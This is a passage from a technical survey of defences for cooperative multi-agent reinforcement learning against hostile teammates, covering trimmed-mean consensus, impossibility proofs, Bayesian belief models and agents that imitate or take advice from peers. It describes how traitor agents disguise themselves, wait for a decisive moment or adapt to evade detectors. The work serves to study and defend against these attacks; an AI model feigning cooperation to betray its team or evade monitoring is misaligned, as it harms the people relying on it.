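Earlier defences had applied this rule, known as the trimmed mean, to each parameter separately. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example where this fails. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state and −3, −2 and −1 in another. They estimate the team's reward as λ₁ + λ₂s, where s is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The right parameters are 2 and −4, but a hostile teammate keeps sending 5 and −10. In the simulation, the agents' estimate for the first state rose above 3, the highest reward any of them receives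 there. Trimming had limited each parameter, but no honest agent's experience supported the resulting combination.

Their solution is to turn each message into a single number before trimming. Because all the agents use the same features, an honest learning step can move the parameters in only one direction, and the length of the move depends on the size of the prediction error that the sender has just corrected. Agent i can therefore estimate sender j's error as

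e_ij = f·(λ̃_j − λ_i) / (α‖f‖²),

where λ̃_j is what j sent, f is the list of current feature values and α is the step size. The estimate is exact once the two agents agree on their parameters. Agent i discards up to H errors above its own and up to H below, averages those that remain, and applies the result to its own parameters. A hostile member can still send any parameters it likes, but they now affect the receiver only through this one number.

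Suppose the honest agents already hold the right parameters and the team is in the first state. Their errors are −1, 0 and 1. With the step size of 0.05 from the example, the hostile message amounts to an error of (5 − 2)/0.05 = 60, so every honest agent discards it. But the agent whose own error is 0 also discards the lowest value, which is the −1 from an honest teammate. It averages the remaining 0 and 1 to get 0.5, while the honest average is 0, so its estimate drifts upwards even though it rejected the hostile message.

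Trimming can also split a team. For example, suppose two honest agents hold 0 and 1, and a hostile member sends −5 to the first and 6 to the second. The first discards −5 and 1, and the second discards 6 and 0, so neither ever changes its value and they never agree. To rule this out, the defence requires a network that is (2H + 1)-robust: of any two separate groups of agents, at least one must contain an agent with at least 2H + 1 neighbours outside its own group. That agent can discard 2H values and still use at least one from outside its group. For H = 1, a fully linked team of four is not robust enough, because if it is split into two pairs, each agent has only two neighbours outside its own pair. Five fully linked agents are enough.

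Under these conditions, Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' policies converge to the neighbourhood of a local maximum of their own average return. The neighbourhood grows with the differences between the honest agents' rewards, and its size is hard to calculate in advance. It disappears from the estimates if all the honest rewards are identical, but then each agent could learn the team's reward from its own and would not need its teammates' estimates. The proof also assumes that the hostile members' policies eventually settle down. The defence protects only the estimates, so a hostile member can still occupy another agent's goal, and the honest agents can at best learn to work around it.

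The experiments returned to the 6 × 6 grid, this time with 10,000 episodes and five repetitions of each scenario. They used a neural-network version of the method, which trims the hidden layers in the ordinary way and applies the new rule only to the output layer, so the proof does not cover it. The researchers compared no trimming (H = 0) with H = 1:

| Fifth member | No trimming | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
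| Honest | Near-optimal policies | Near-optimal policies |
| Sends its estimates but never averages | The others maximise its objective | The others maximise their own average |
| Sends constant parameters | The others perform poorly | The others escape the attack |
| Sends estimates trained on the negative of the others' rewards | The others' returns are driven down | Near-optimal policies |

Trimming barely reduced performance when nobody attacked. The last attack is a better test of the inherited objective than the original simulation, because its false objective depended on what the honest agents did. The hostile members kept changing their policies in these tests, so the defence worked in at least some cases outside the proof's assumptions.

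### Limits that apply to every algorithm

*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no filter can recover the honest members' average exactly, even in a setting that favors the defenders. Every agent can communicate directly with every other, all of them see the full state, and the policies are fixed, so the agents only have to work out how good those policies are. The Byzantine members act as they should in the environment and can lie only in their messages.

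The proof, like Sun and Wang's, uses a traitor that follows the algorithm perfectly. Suppose four agents have constant rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average over the honest agents is 3 if agent 1 is the traitor and 2 if agent 4 is. Agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same answer, and it must be wrong in at least one of them. Inferring who is hostile, for example by Bayesian reasoning, would not help here, because the traitor's conduct gives no evidence. The error is mild, since the honest agents may merely have counted the reward of a member that behaved well.

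A second theorem matters more in practice. Suppose the honest agents will accept any weighted average of their rewards, as long as the traitor's messages cannot push the answer outside the range of the honest rewards. Let the four agents' rewards be 1, 2, 2 and 4. An acceptable answer lies between 1 and 2 if agent 4 is the traitor, and between 2 and 4 if agent 1 is. Agents 2 and 3 cannot tell which case holds, so they must answer 2. But if agent 4 was the traitor, the honest rewards were 1, 2 and 2, and a weighted average of these equals 2 only if agent 1 has no weight. In general, Hairi and colleagues show that with H honest members and up to f traitors, no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight to more than H − f of the honest members. A team protected in this way may therefore ignore an honest member whose reward is unusual. For example, if that member is the only robot working in a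 flooded aisle, its teammates could learn to disregard the flood.

The same researchers propose a trimmed-mean algorithm and prove that its honest members eventually agree when each estimate has a single parameter. They do not prove that the value agreed on is good, or even that it stops changing. They tested the algorithm on a navigation task with 40 features, ten agents and two malicious members, while all the agents moved at random. Even under an attack designed to defeat trimming, its prediction error was close to that of ordinary averaging with no attacker. Under a rival rule called Krum, each agent adopts the received set of parameters that is closest to the others. Krum produced close agreement on poor estimates, so agreement among the honest members does not show that they have resisted an attack.

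### Exact recovery from corrupted links

In two papers, Lee and Panagou (2026) recover the exact result of an unattacked team by assuming a weaker attacker. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* assumes that every team member is honest and that an attacker can only alter or drop messages in transit. In Q-learning, agents estimate the value of each action in each state and choose the best one. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to the kind of algorithm that Figura and colleagues attacked, which has separate parameters for policies and values.

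Both methods have each agent forward the messages it receives, so that copies of a message arrive by several routes. In the second paper, the attacker can corrupt at most F transmissions at each step. If two agents are linked by 2F + 1 routes, at least F + 1 true copies arrive and at most F false copies can agree, so the receiver accepts a value only when F + 1 copies agree. The network has to be arranged so that if one agent accepts a second agent's values, the second also accepts the first's. Trimming breaks this symmetry, since an agent may accept values from a teammate that discards the agent's own. Some agents' rewards then count for more than others', which biases the result even when no false value is accepted.

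This bias can change what a team does. In a test of the Q-learning method, ten robots had to learn which pair to assign to each of six tasks, while an attacker sent a value of 10,000 over one randomly chosen link in each round. Robots that used trimming learned the wrong pair for four of the six tasks, while robots that cross-checked copies learned the best pair for all six. The network satisfied the robustness condition for trimming, but that condition guarantees only that the learned values are close to the correct ones, and in four tasks the remaining error was enough to make the wrong pair look best. The second paper reports a similar gap when ten agents had to form a circle around a landmark. With one or two corrupted links, the new method matched the reward of an unattacked team, while plain trimming and the projection defence both settled at lower rewards.

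The new network condition is also easier to check. The computation grows with the cube of the number of agents, whereas checking (2F + 1)-robustness is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every network. But comparing copies of a message shows only that it arrived as its sender wrote it. This would not detect the stubborn member in the original attack, who sends the same estimates to everyone, because all the copies would match.

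## Theory and tests of teams that do not know which member is hostile

Comparing and trimming messages does not stop a member that causes harm through its actions. An agent on the same team must decide how much to rely on its partners without knowing which of them are honest. One traitor can exploit an agent that trusts everyone, but an agent that guards against everyone loses the benefits of cooperation even when nobody is hostile.

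Suppose a warehouse robot can lift heavy crates with a partner or carry light ones alone. Its average earnings per trip are:

| | Honest partner | Hostile partner |
|---|---|---|
| Lift together | 10 | 0 |
| Carry alone | 8 | 6 |

If the partner is hostile with probability p, the robot earns on average 10(1 − p) by lifting together and 8(1 − p) + 6p = 8 − 2p by carrying alone. The two are equal at p = 0.25. At p = 0.1 the robot should lift together (9 against 7.8), and at p = 0.4 it should carry alone (7.2 against 6).

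A robot that knew its partner's type would do better than either fixed choice. At p = 0.25 it would earn 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 per trip, while each of those earns 7.5. So evidence about the partner is worth up to 1.5 per trip.

Such evidence might come from punctuality. A robot that starts at p = 0.1 puts the odds that its partner is hostile at 1 to 9. If honest partners arrive late for 10% of lifts and hostile ones for 50%, then by Bayes' rule a late arrival multiplies those odds by 0.5/0.1 = 5. This raises p to 0.36, and the robot should now carry alone. A punctual arrival after that multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.9, which lowers p to 0.24 and makes lifting together slightly better again.

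### A model with hidden types

Li and colleagues' 2023 paper on Byzantine agents extends this reasoning to whole teams and long tasks by adding hidden types to the Dec-POMDP. At the start of each episode, each agent i randomly receives a type θ_i, which is 0 for a cooperative agent and 1 for a hostile one. Types stay the same throughout the episode, and at most one agent is hostile. A hostile agent's normal policy still proposes an action, but an attacker's policy π̂ replaces that action with another, and the shared reward depends on the replacement.

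Honest agents never see the types. Each honest agent i has a belief b_i = p(θ | H_i), the probability of each assignment of types θ given its own history H_i, and updates it by Bayes' rule. An ordinary Dec-POMDP is the special case in which every type is 0. Some earlier methods train for the worst case without beliefs, which amounts to assuming that every type is 1.

The model allows two standards of robustness. A policy that is robust *ex ante* weighs the types by their prior odds:

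max_π E_{p(θ)} [ min_π̂ V_θ(s) ].

A policy that is robust *ex interim* weighs them by its current belief:

max_π E_{p(θ|H)} [ min_π̂ V_θ(s) ].

V_θ(s) is the expected return from state s when the types are θ, and the inner minimum means that a hostile agent reduces this return as much as it can. The ex ante and ex interim objectives differ only in their weights. With a prior of 0.1, the ex ante robot keeps lifting crates with its partner however often the partner is late, while the ex interim robot stops at the first late arrival.

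The ex ante standard is a rather weak baseline. A policy that maximised expected return over the whole episode would respond to late arrivals even if it never calculated a belief, because a belief only summarises a history. The ex ante objective excludes this response by returning to the prior after every history. The comparison is therefore between using evidence about teammates and ignoring it, and it would be surprising if ignoring it performed better.

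### What the proofs establish

Li and colleagues prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist. In an equilibrium, no honest agent can do better by changing its policy alone, and the attacker does as much harm as it can against the honest agents' policies. The proof treats the attacker's substitutions as part of the environment's response to the honest agents. If the states, observations and actions are finite and the policies do not change over time, each agent's best replies to the others form a convex set, and a limit of best replies is itself a best reply. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one combination of policies that are all best replies to one another.

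The equilibrium may require agents to act at random. In one of the test games, two agents earn a point for choosing the same action in one state and different actions in another. A hostile partner that can predict the honest agent's choice will always deny it the point. If the honest agent tosses a coin, it gets the point half the time whatever the partner does.

The second proof shows that, if an episode goes on forever, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against a worst-case attacker, whichever agent is hostile. Bayesian beliefs converge to the true types over the episode. The ex interim policy then maximises return for those types, while the ex ante policy still compromises to allow for others.

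The proposition assumes a finite number of types, each with a prior above zero. If the prior rules out two traitors, no amount of evidence will make the agents suspect two. The type must also stay fixed. If an attacker takes over a teammate halfway through an episode, the teammate's earlier good conduct counts in the attacker's favour.

The honest agents must also find the best *joint* response to the true types, and the existence proof does not guarantee that they will. Suppose two honest agents earn 10 if both go through door A, 1 if both go through door B, and nothing if they split up. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. A team that knows exactly who is hostile could therefore settle on B and do worse than an ex ante team that settled on A.

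The most important premise is that behaviour eventually reveals type. Suppose a traitor always arrives on time and waits for one valuable crate before betraying the team. If the robot knows that traitors may do this, a punctual arrival is equally likely from either type, so its belief never changes. The ex interim policy then has no advantage, because it still uses the prior weights.

An ex interim robot can even do worse than an ex ante one if it has the wrong idea of how traitors behave. Say the prior is 0.3 and the robot still expects hostile partners to be late half the time. An ex ante robot carries alone and earns 6 on the day the traitor strikes. An ex interim robot sees one punctual arrival, lowers p to 0.19, starts lifting with its partner and earns 0 on that day. After ten punctual arrivals, the robot would need to see four late ones in a row to become cautious again. This doesn't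 contradict the theorem, which assumes that agents update their beliefs using the attacker's actual policy. Trained agents don't have that policy, because they know only the attackers they met in training.

Waiting has a drawback for the traitor, because it does no harm while it cooperates. With a discount factor of 0.99, damage done 100 steps later counts only 37% as much. Where harm builds up steadily, a patient traitor gives up most of it. If the task has one decisive moment, the traitor loses almost nothing by waiting for it, and the task may end before any limit theorem becomes relevant.

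Attackers can also learn to evade a detector. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* warns that its message filter can quickly become ineffective once malicious agents know about it and adapt. The paper therefore treats the filter and the attacker as opponents in a zero-sum game. Its algorithm builds up a collection of attacker and defender policies, scores each pairing, and finds the equilibrium mixture of the policies collected so far. This prepares the filter for adaptive attackers, but only those the search has found.

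### The algorithm and its first tests

Li and colleagues' algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, adds beliefs and an attacker to MAPPO, one of the common cooperative algorithms. Training repeats four steps:

1. The trainer draws the types. Half the time nobody is hostile, and otherwise each agent is equally likely to be the traitor.
2. During the episode, a belief network reads each honest agent's history and estimates who is hostile. The agent's policy network receives this estimate as an input.
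3. The trainer, which knows the true types, corrects the belief network's errors.
4. The trainer adjusts the honest policies to raise the return and the attacker's policy to lower it. The attacker learns in every round and the honest agents only in every fifth or tenth, so they face an attacker that has nearly caught up with them.

The belief network replaces Bayes' rule, which an agent could not apply without knowing the other agents' policies. The training method provably converges to an ex interim equilibrium with probability 1, but the proof relies on assumptions that nobody can check for a large neural network. These include that a globally stable equilibrium exists and that every combination of state, action and type is visited infinitely often.

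They froze each trained team and then trained a new attacker against each member's teammates in turn. Each task had five training runs. The tasks were a 100-round version of the matching game described above, a foraging task with four agents, and a StarCraft battle in which four marines, one of them hostile, faced three enemies. Under attack, the team came close to the highest possible return, which was 50 in the matching game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft. It did about as well as a comparison team that was told the true types. Without an attacker, it matched ordinary MAPPO.

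Li and colleagues also tried random teammates, corrupted observations and attackers trained against other algorithms. EIR-MAPPO's average reward across all the disturbances was higher than the baselines' by 5.81% in the matching game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft.

The StarCraft battles show how beliefs helped. Under two older algorithms, two honest marines followed a traitor that walked away, leaving the third to face three enemies. A team trained to the ex ante standard mistook an advancing traitor for a rescuer, so two marines withdrew and exposed a weaker one. The EIR-MAPPO team pulled back its injured marines, sent a healthy one forward and concentrated its fire.

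The test conditions favoured the defence. The experimenters turned off collisions in foraging, so the traitor could not block anyone, and StarCraft's rules kept it from shooting its allies. The three honest marines were still evenly matched against three enemies. The unavoidable loss was therefore small, and most of the remaining loss was induced. Every test also had exactly one traitor from the first step, as in training. The weights were frozen, so the tests could not reveal inherited behaviour.

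### Attackers with unknown aims

A real attacker may not want to minimise the team's reward. A hijacked delivery robot might be trying to reach a particular room, and it would harm the team only when the team got in its way. Kazari and Dán (2026) argue in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* that a team trained for the worst case may respond badly to such an attacker. The team may also overfit to the attacker it trained with, which may not be the worst one because training can get stuck in a local optimum.

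In their model an agent's type is any number from 0 to 1. Type 0 wants what the team wants, type 1 wants to minimise the team's reward, and every type in between has some other reward of its own. The team's target is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each policy is the best available after every history given the agent's beliefs, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. They score a policy π by its Bayesian regret,

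R(π) = E [ max_π′ V(π′, ρ) − V(π, ρ) ],

where ρ is the attacker's policy and the average runs over the hostile member and its type. This is the induced loss, averaged over possible attackers.

Nobody can train against a continuum of types, so Kazari and Dán divide attackers by how much damage they do. They first train a reference team with no attacker and record its return, V_max. They then find V_min, the lowest return that a given hostile member can force on that reference team. An attacker that brings the return down to V has severity

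η = (V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min).

One StarCraft scenario had V_max = 15.3 and V_min = 4. An attacker that holds the reference team to 10 has severity 5.3/11.3 = 0.47, which puts it in the second of four equal bands. The BATPAL algorithm trains one attacker per band to do the most harm it can to the current team while staying in its band. To do this, it runs each attacker with both the current team and the reference team. The current team learns a single policy for all the bands, with a belief about which member is hostile and how severe the attack is. This gives an equilibrium of the simplified game, which has a few types, but only approximates an equilibrium of the original game.

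If a team keeps following the reference policy, an attacker in band k of K can lower its value by at most k/K of the range, so the best policy for that band has a regret of at most k(V_max − V_min)/K. With four bands in the StarCraft example, this bound is about 2.8 for the mildest attackers and 11.3 for the harshest, which is no better than with a single band. The bound assumes that the agents see the full state and have a policy made for the right member and band. It does not cover the time they need to work out which policy applies.

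Damage is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Kazari and Dán prove that attackers with very different severities must act differently, but attackers that act differently can still have the same severity. In the earlier three-goal example, the feinting agent and the blocking agent would have the same severity, although a better response helps only against the feints.

### How well beliefs work against unfamiliar attackers

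Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL with four bands in foraging, a particle world and several StarCraft scenarios. Three of the attackers were new to every method. One simply minimised the team's reward. The other two also tried to look normal to their teammates, one of them more than the other. The win rates in a StarCraft scenario with five agents were:

| Attacker | MAPPO | EIR-MAPPO | BATPAL | Team trained for this attacker |
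|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Undisguised | 0% | 35% | 72% | 75% |
| Partly disguised | 10% | 27% | 52% | 83% |
| More disguised | 38% | 56% | 71% | 90% |

BATPAL came within 3 points of the specially trained team against the undisguised attacker, but fell 31 points short against the partly disguised one. The gap was also widest against the partly disguised attacker in the other three tasks of the main comparison, at 8 to 18 points. An attacker that does moderate harm while looking fairly normal seems to be the hardest for a team that relies on beliefs about who is hostile. The attacker that put more weight on looking normal did less damage here, perhaps because it had to cooperate more. None of these attackers was trained to cooperate fully until a decisive moment, so the tests do not show how BATPAL would fare against one that was.

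The foraging results qualify Li and colleagues' finding that robustness does not reduce performance when nobody attacks. In a task with five agents, Kazari and Dán found that EIR-MAPPO scored 0.59 without an attacker, while ordinary MAPPO scored 0.97. These scores are normalised from returns that ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, so the actual returns were roughly 0.60 and 0.73, a loss of nearly a fifth. BATPAL scored 1.00, so training with beliefs doesn't inherently cause this loss, but a team may well incur it.

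Another experiment makes it harder to explain why beliefs help. In the StarCraft scenario, the win rate against the undisguised attacker fell from 72% to 33% when the researchers removed the belief network, and to 34% when they gave the agents the true type instead of an estimate. They say the true type did worse than the estimate because it records only how severe an attack is, not what kind. Loss of memory may be another reason. In the settings they list, only the belief network carries information from one step to the next, so replacing its estimate with a fixed label would remove the agents' record of what a teammate has been doing. Li and colleagues' settings are similar, so memory may also account for some of the advantage over their ex ante team. In the particle world, true types helped against one unfamiliar attacker and hurt against two.

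BATPAL's performance also depends on the number of bands. Its win rate against the undisguised attacker was 16% with three bands instead of four, and 79% with five. Training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary MAPPO, while EIR-MAPPO took 2.1 to 3.5 times as long, so most of the extra time comes from training against attackers, which both methods do.

Several traitors are harder to handle than one. In a StarCraft scenario with ten agents, Kazari and Dán trained a version for three hostile members. It won 32% of battles against two undisguised attackers and none against three. Both the beliefs and the training have to cover all 120 ways to choose three traitors from ten agents.

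### Learning while the traitor is present

Both algorithms train in a simulator where the trainer knows who is hostile. Sun and Wang (August 2026) study what a team can learn without such a simulator. In their model, a central controller plans an action for every member. The compromised members see the plan and may replace their own actions. The controller sees the plan, the state and the reward, but not who is compromised or what they actually did. The same members stay compromised for all K episodes, and the controller starts with no prior odds.

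The controller's aim is to find a policy with the best guaranteed return, v*. Sun and Wang split its shortfall into two parts:

Σ (v* − W(π_k)) = Σ (v* − m_k) + Σ (m_k − W(π_k)).

As before, W(π_k) is the return that the policy in episode k guarantees against every possible attack, and m_k is its expected return against the attack that occurs. Suppose the best guarantee is 8, the current policy guarantees 5, and the team earns 7 because the traitor holds back. The full shortfall is 3, but the team's earnings are only 1 below the best guarantee. The other 2, called the response gap, never show up in the rewards.

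Their algorithm limits the part of the shortfall that does show up, without working out who the traitor is. Over K episodes, that part's expected total is at most of order H²S√(AK), ignoring logarithms, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. The bound on the average per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. If the traitor does its worst against every policy the controller tries, the response gap is zero and the same bound covers the full shortfall.

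However, the proved guarantee is useful only after a very large number of episodes. With ten states, ten steps and two agents with two actions each, the constants in the theorem put the bound below the largest possible loss only after about 84 billion episodes. Real learning may be much faster than the bound, but the bound gets worse for larger teams, since three agents with five actions each already have 125 joint actions. The algorithm also has to solve a difficult planning problem before every episode, and Sun and Wang do not show that any efficient method can solve it.

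The team's best strategy depends on what the compromised members can see. If they see the plan before they act, a fixed plan is as good as a random one, because they can respond to the result of any coin toss. If they must act without seeing it, the team sometimes has to randomise, as in the matching game.

Sun and Wang's proof shows that a traitor that holds back can make the guarantee impossible to learn, even if the controller knows which agent is the traitor. Suppose agent 2 is compromised and the controller knows it. Agent 1 chooses 0 or 1, and one of these choices is safe. The team earns 1 if agent 1 makes the safe choice or if agent 2 plays its harmless action, and otherwise earns 0. Agent 2 always plays the harmless action, so the reward is always 1 and the controller learns nothing about which choice is safe. If the controller picks 0 with probability q, it guarantees q when 0 is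 safe and 1 − q when 1 is safe. The best possible guarantee is 1 in both cases, so the two shortfalls add up to 1 in every episode. After 1,000 episodes with perfect scores, the controller's total shortfall is at least 500 in one of the two cases.

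## Experiments on agents that match, copy or take advice from teammates

Sun and Wang's controller learns only from the rewards it receives. Many cooperative learners also learn from one another, so a malicious teammate can influence them without changing their rewards. For example, a warehouse robot might repeatedly park across an aisle to delay deliveries. A learner that copies actions will park there too. A learner that tries to do what its teammates predict may keep out of the aisle because the hostile robot expects it to. A learner that has adopted the hostile robot's goal will find its own ways to delay deliveries, such as blocking the loading dock. All three lower the team's score, but only the third has acquired a harmful goal.

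### How ELIGN rewards predictable behaviour

ELIGN pays agents for matching predictions. Each agent i trains a small neural network f_i, called its dynamics model, to predict its next observation from its current observation o_i and its action a_i. In the ideal form of the reward, every neighbour j applies its own model to agent i's situation, and agent i earns

r_in = −(1/|N(i)|) Σ_{j∈N(i)} ‖ o′_i − f_j(o_i, a_i) ‖.

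Here o′_i is what agent i observes next, and N(i) is the set of agents within its field of view, including itself. The double bars denote the distance between prediction and outcome, so the reward is zero when every neighbour predicts perfectly and negative otherwise. The agent's total reward is r_ex + β·r_in, where r_ex is the team's reward for the task and β is 1 divided by the number of dimensions in the observation.

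Agents that train separately have no access to one another's models. Ma and colleagues therefore substitute agent i's own model for its neighbour's, and give it only the part of the scene that both agents can see:

r_in = −(1/|N(i)|) Σ_{j∈N(i)} ‖ o′_{i∩j} − f_i(o_{i∩j}, a_i) ‖.

This substitution greatly limits what an attacker can do. In the ideal form, a hostile teammate with a false model could penalise agent i for useful acts. The decentralised form does not use the teammate's model, so the teammate can influence agent i only through what agent i observes and which neighbours count, since it adds a term to the average whenever it comes into view. For example, it might move erratically beside a goal. Because agent i observes its position and velocity, agent i would predict badly there and earn less for covering that goal.

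Both formulas also give the model agent i's action as an input, so the mismatch is zero if the model correctly predicts the action's result, even if nobody expected the action. ELIGN therefore penalises actions with unpredictable results, although Ma and colleagues describe it as encouraging the actions that teammates expect. A traitor could exploit the ideal form only if its model mispredicted the results of useful actions.

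Ma and colleagues compared three versions of the reward with the task reward alone and with curiosity rewards, which pay agents for reaching situations they predict badly. The average rewards per test episode in the particle worlds were:

| Task | Task reward alone | Better curiosity reward | Predictable to itself | Predictable to teammates | Unpredictable to adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
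| Navigation, 3 agents | 139 | 134 | 156 | 141 | – |
| Navigation, 4 agents of two types | 284 | 286 | 292 | 312 | – |
| Hiding the goal from an adversary | 94 | 85 | 70 | 102 | 92 |
| Escaping predators | −4.7 | −3.6 | −7.6 | −7.7 | −2.5 |
| Keeping adversaries from a goal | 4.6 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 19.5 |

In every task, some version of ELIGN did best, but it was not always the version that considers teammates. In three-agent navigation, the best version made agents predictable only to themselves. The teammate version beat training on the task reward alone by 2 points, with standard errors of 8 and 14, so that experiment is little evidence that matching teammates helped. With four agents of two types, the teammate version gained 27 points, with standard errors of 11 and 13.

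ELIGN also helped agents divide the work. When Ma and colleagues started all the agents at equal distances from every goal, ELIGN agents tended to head for different goals, while agents without it went for the same one. This habit is useful with honest teammates, but the feinting agent in the earlier three-goal example exploits it.

### When a false expectation wins

We can work out from the formula, without an experiment, when a false expectation would change an agent's choice. Suppose the observation has ten dimensions, so β is 0.1. A useful act earns a task reward of 1, but its result differs from the prediction by 4. A harmful act earns no task reward, and its result differs from the prediction by 0.5. The useful act scores 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 and the harmful act scores −0.05, so the agent chooses the useful act. If neither act earns any task reward, the scores are −0.4 and −0.05, and the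 agent chooses the harmful act.

In general, the harmful act wins if

β (d_useful − d_harmful) > R_useful − R_harmful,

where d is the mismatch and R the task reward. In the example the left side is 0.35, so any task advantage above 0.35 protects the agent.

Delayed rewards weaken that protection. Ma and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 in the particle worlds. Suppose the useful course takes three steps, each with the same extra mismatch of 3.5, and gives its single point on the third. The total mismatch penalty is 0.35 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.90), or about 1.00, while the delayed point is worth only 0.90. The harmful course now has the higher return, even though the task rewards the useful one. Tasks with rare or late rewards are therefore the most vulnerable to this problem, and Ma and colleagues designed ELIGN for such tasks.

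Honest neighbours weaken the attack by reducing the traitor's share of the average. Suppose only the traitor's model is false. If the average covers agent i, one honest teammate and the traitor, the false model must produce a gap of 10.5 to shift the average by 3.5. If the average covers only agent i and the traitor, a gap of 7 is enough.

### The nearest tests of ELIGN

Three of Ma and colleagues' experiments come close to the missing test. In one, they added random noise to the dynamics model's predictions, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2, in one cooperative and one competitive task. Performance fell as the model became less accurate, although the model's error accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in performance (R² = 0.242). Random noise affects the predictions for useful and harmful acts alike, but a malicious teammate would want errors mainly in the predictions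 for useful acts. The experiment therefore probably understates the damage a malicious teammate could do with errors of the same size.

In the experiment with unfamiliar partners, the teammate version of ELIGN scored 512 in five-agent navigation, compared with 435 for agents trained on the task reward alone. ELIGN agents evidently did not depend on the habits of particular partners. But these partners had the same reward, so trusting them did no harm.

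The version for competitive tasks reverses the sign of the reward, so agents gain reward by surprising their adversaries. It did best in three of the four competitive tasks, though only narrowly in a football exercise (0.025 against 0.024 for the better curiosity reward). It works only if the agents know who their adversaries are. If the team has labelled a traitor as a teammate, the agents get more reward for being predictable to it, when they need to be unpredictable.

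A limited search of the later literature found no study that pairs ELIGN agents with a malicious teammate. Such a study would need only a small change to the existing set-up. One team member would earn reward when the others leave goals uncovered, and ELIGN's reward formula would still count that member as a neighbour.

### Learning by watching companions

An agent may learn to follow others without any reward for doing so. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, put learners on a 13 × 13 grid with three goals. An agent earned 1 point for the first goal it reached and for each further goal in the right order, and lost 1.5 for a goal out of order. The goals looked identical, so an agent could find the order only by risking penalties or by watching another agent. Each agent kept its own reward, so its companions could serve as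 guides but were not strictly teammates.

Learners that trained alone stopped after the first goal and earned 1. Ordinary reinforcement learners did no better with two experts beside them. The researchers explain that watching an expert succeed barely changes the network of an agent that hasn't earned any reward, because there is nothing to reinforce. They then also trained the learners to predict their next view, which the learners could do well only by anticipating the expert's movements. Most of these learners outscored the experts, because they waited while an expert took the penalties of finding the order and then followed it.

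Prediction is safer here than in ELIGN because it shapes the learner's network without rewarding the learner for meeting other agents' expectations. Ndousse and colleagues note that a learner that gets little reward from following another agent can learn to stop following it.

They also varied the quality of the companions. Learners with imperfect experts still beat those that trained alone, but surpassed the experts in only one run in five. In a maze new to the learners, the companions were the experts and two agents that moved at random, and the learners still did better than the comparison methods.

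Each agent's colour made it easier for the learner to choose whom to follow. The colour shifted from red towards blue as the agent collected rewards, and shifted back when it incurred a penalty. The environment set the colour from real rewards, so no agent could fake success. But the colour showed only that a companion was succeeding at its own task, so a companion with a different task would turn blue while leading the learner to the wrong place. Ndousse and colleagues left experts with different goals to future work and tested no hostile companions.

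A companion that always walked the wrong way would do little harm in the three-goal game. There are only two possible orders, so the learner could work out the right one from a single penalty of 1.5, and the companion would then be as informative as an expert. With four goals there are six orders, and ruling out one leaves five. A companion that misled the learner only some of the time would be even harder to use as a guide.

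A learner can also do worse after losing good companions. After about 500,000 episodes, one of the learners relied on the experts so heavily that its performance alone declined. It followed them when they were present and avoided exploring when they were absent. When the researchers changed its training to 75% solo episodes and 25% with experts, it could still both follow experts and perform alone, and it did better alone than agents trained only alone. An experimenter who removes a malicious companion and sees the learner struggle should therefore check whether removing an honest one has the same effect.

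Learners do not always copy the experts around them. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents in a large survival game scored about the same whether or not they could see an expert, even with the prediction task that Ndousse and colleagues used. A misleading expert would presumably have had no effect on these agents either.

### Remembering a demonstration

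*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes agents that follow a demonstrator and then repeat the route from memory. The task was a three-dimensional version of the goal-order game. The agents' weights stayed fixed during tests, so anything they learned from the demonstrator was in their short-term memory. The researchers measured the demonstrator's influence by

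CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E,

where E is the expert's score, and A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, for half the episode, or not at all. An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets at once scores about 0.75, and one that also remembers scores about 1.

In a simple fixed task, this measure rose to 0.75, approached 1, and then fell back towards 0 as the agents learned to find the order by trial and error. Reliance on a demonstrator can therefore be temporary, but the agents never became independent of the demonstrator when the researchers kept making the task harder.

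To check that agents used the demonstration, the researchers gave every task two equally good routes and had the expert show only one. According to *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the journal version of the work, the agent's completed circuits went in the demonstrated direction in all 1,000 trials. The agents kept scoring well for several 900-step periods after the demonstrator had gone. The demonstrators in these tests knew the right order, but an agent would remember a wrong route just as well, at least until penalties taught it to abandon that route. A sceptical agent would need to test the route before relying on it.

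*The SocialAI school* tested agents with a peer that gave informative cues if the agent had first completed an introductory exchange with it, and random cues otherwise. The agent had to learn to trust only the cues that followed the introduction, but it could not tell the two kinds apart well enough to solve the task. The random cues were useless rather than hostile, but the result shows that a learner may fail to discount bad guidance even when the situation indicates which guidance is good.

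### Hostile advisers

The most direct test of a malicious guide comes from Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*. Each agent practises in its own copy of the same task. At every step it asks its peers what they would do in its place, and then picks one of their suggestions or its own. It picks suggestion j with a probability proportional to exp(v_j/τ), where v_j is its trust in that peer and τ is a temperature that falls during training. After following peer j's advice, it updates its trust by

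v_j ← (1 − α) v_j + α [ R + γ Q(s′) ],

where R is the immediate reward and Q(s′) is the learner's own estimate of the return from the state it has reached.

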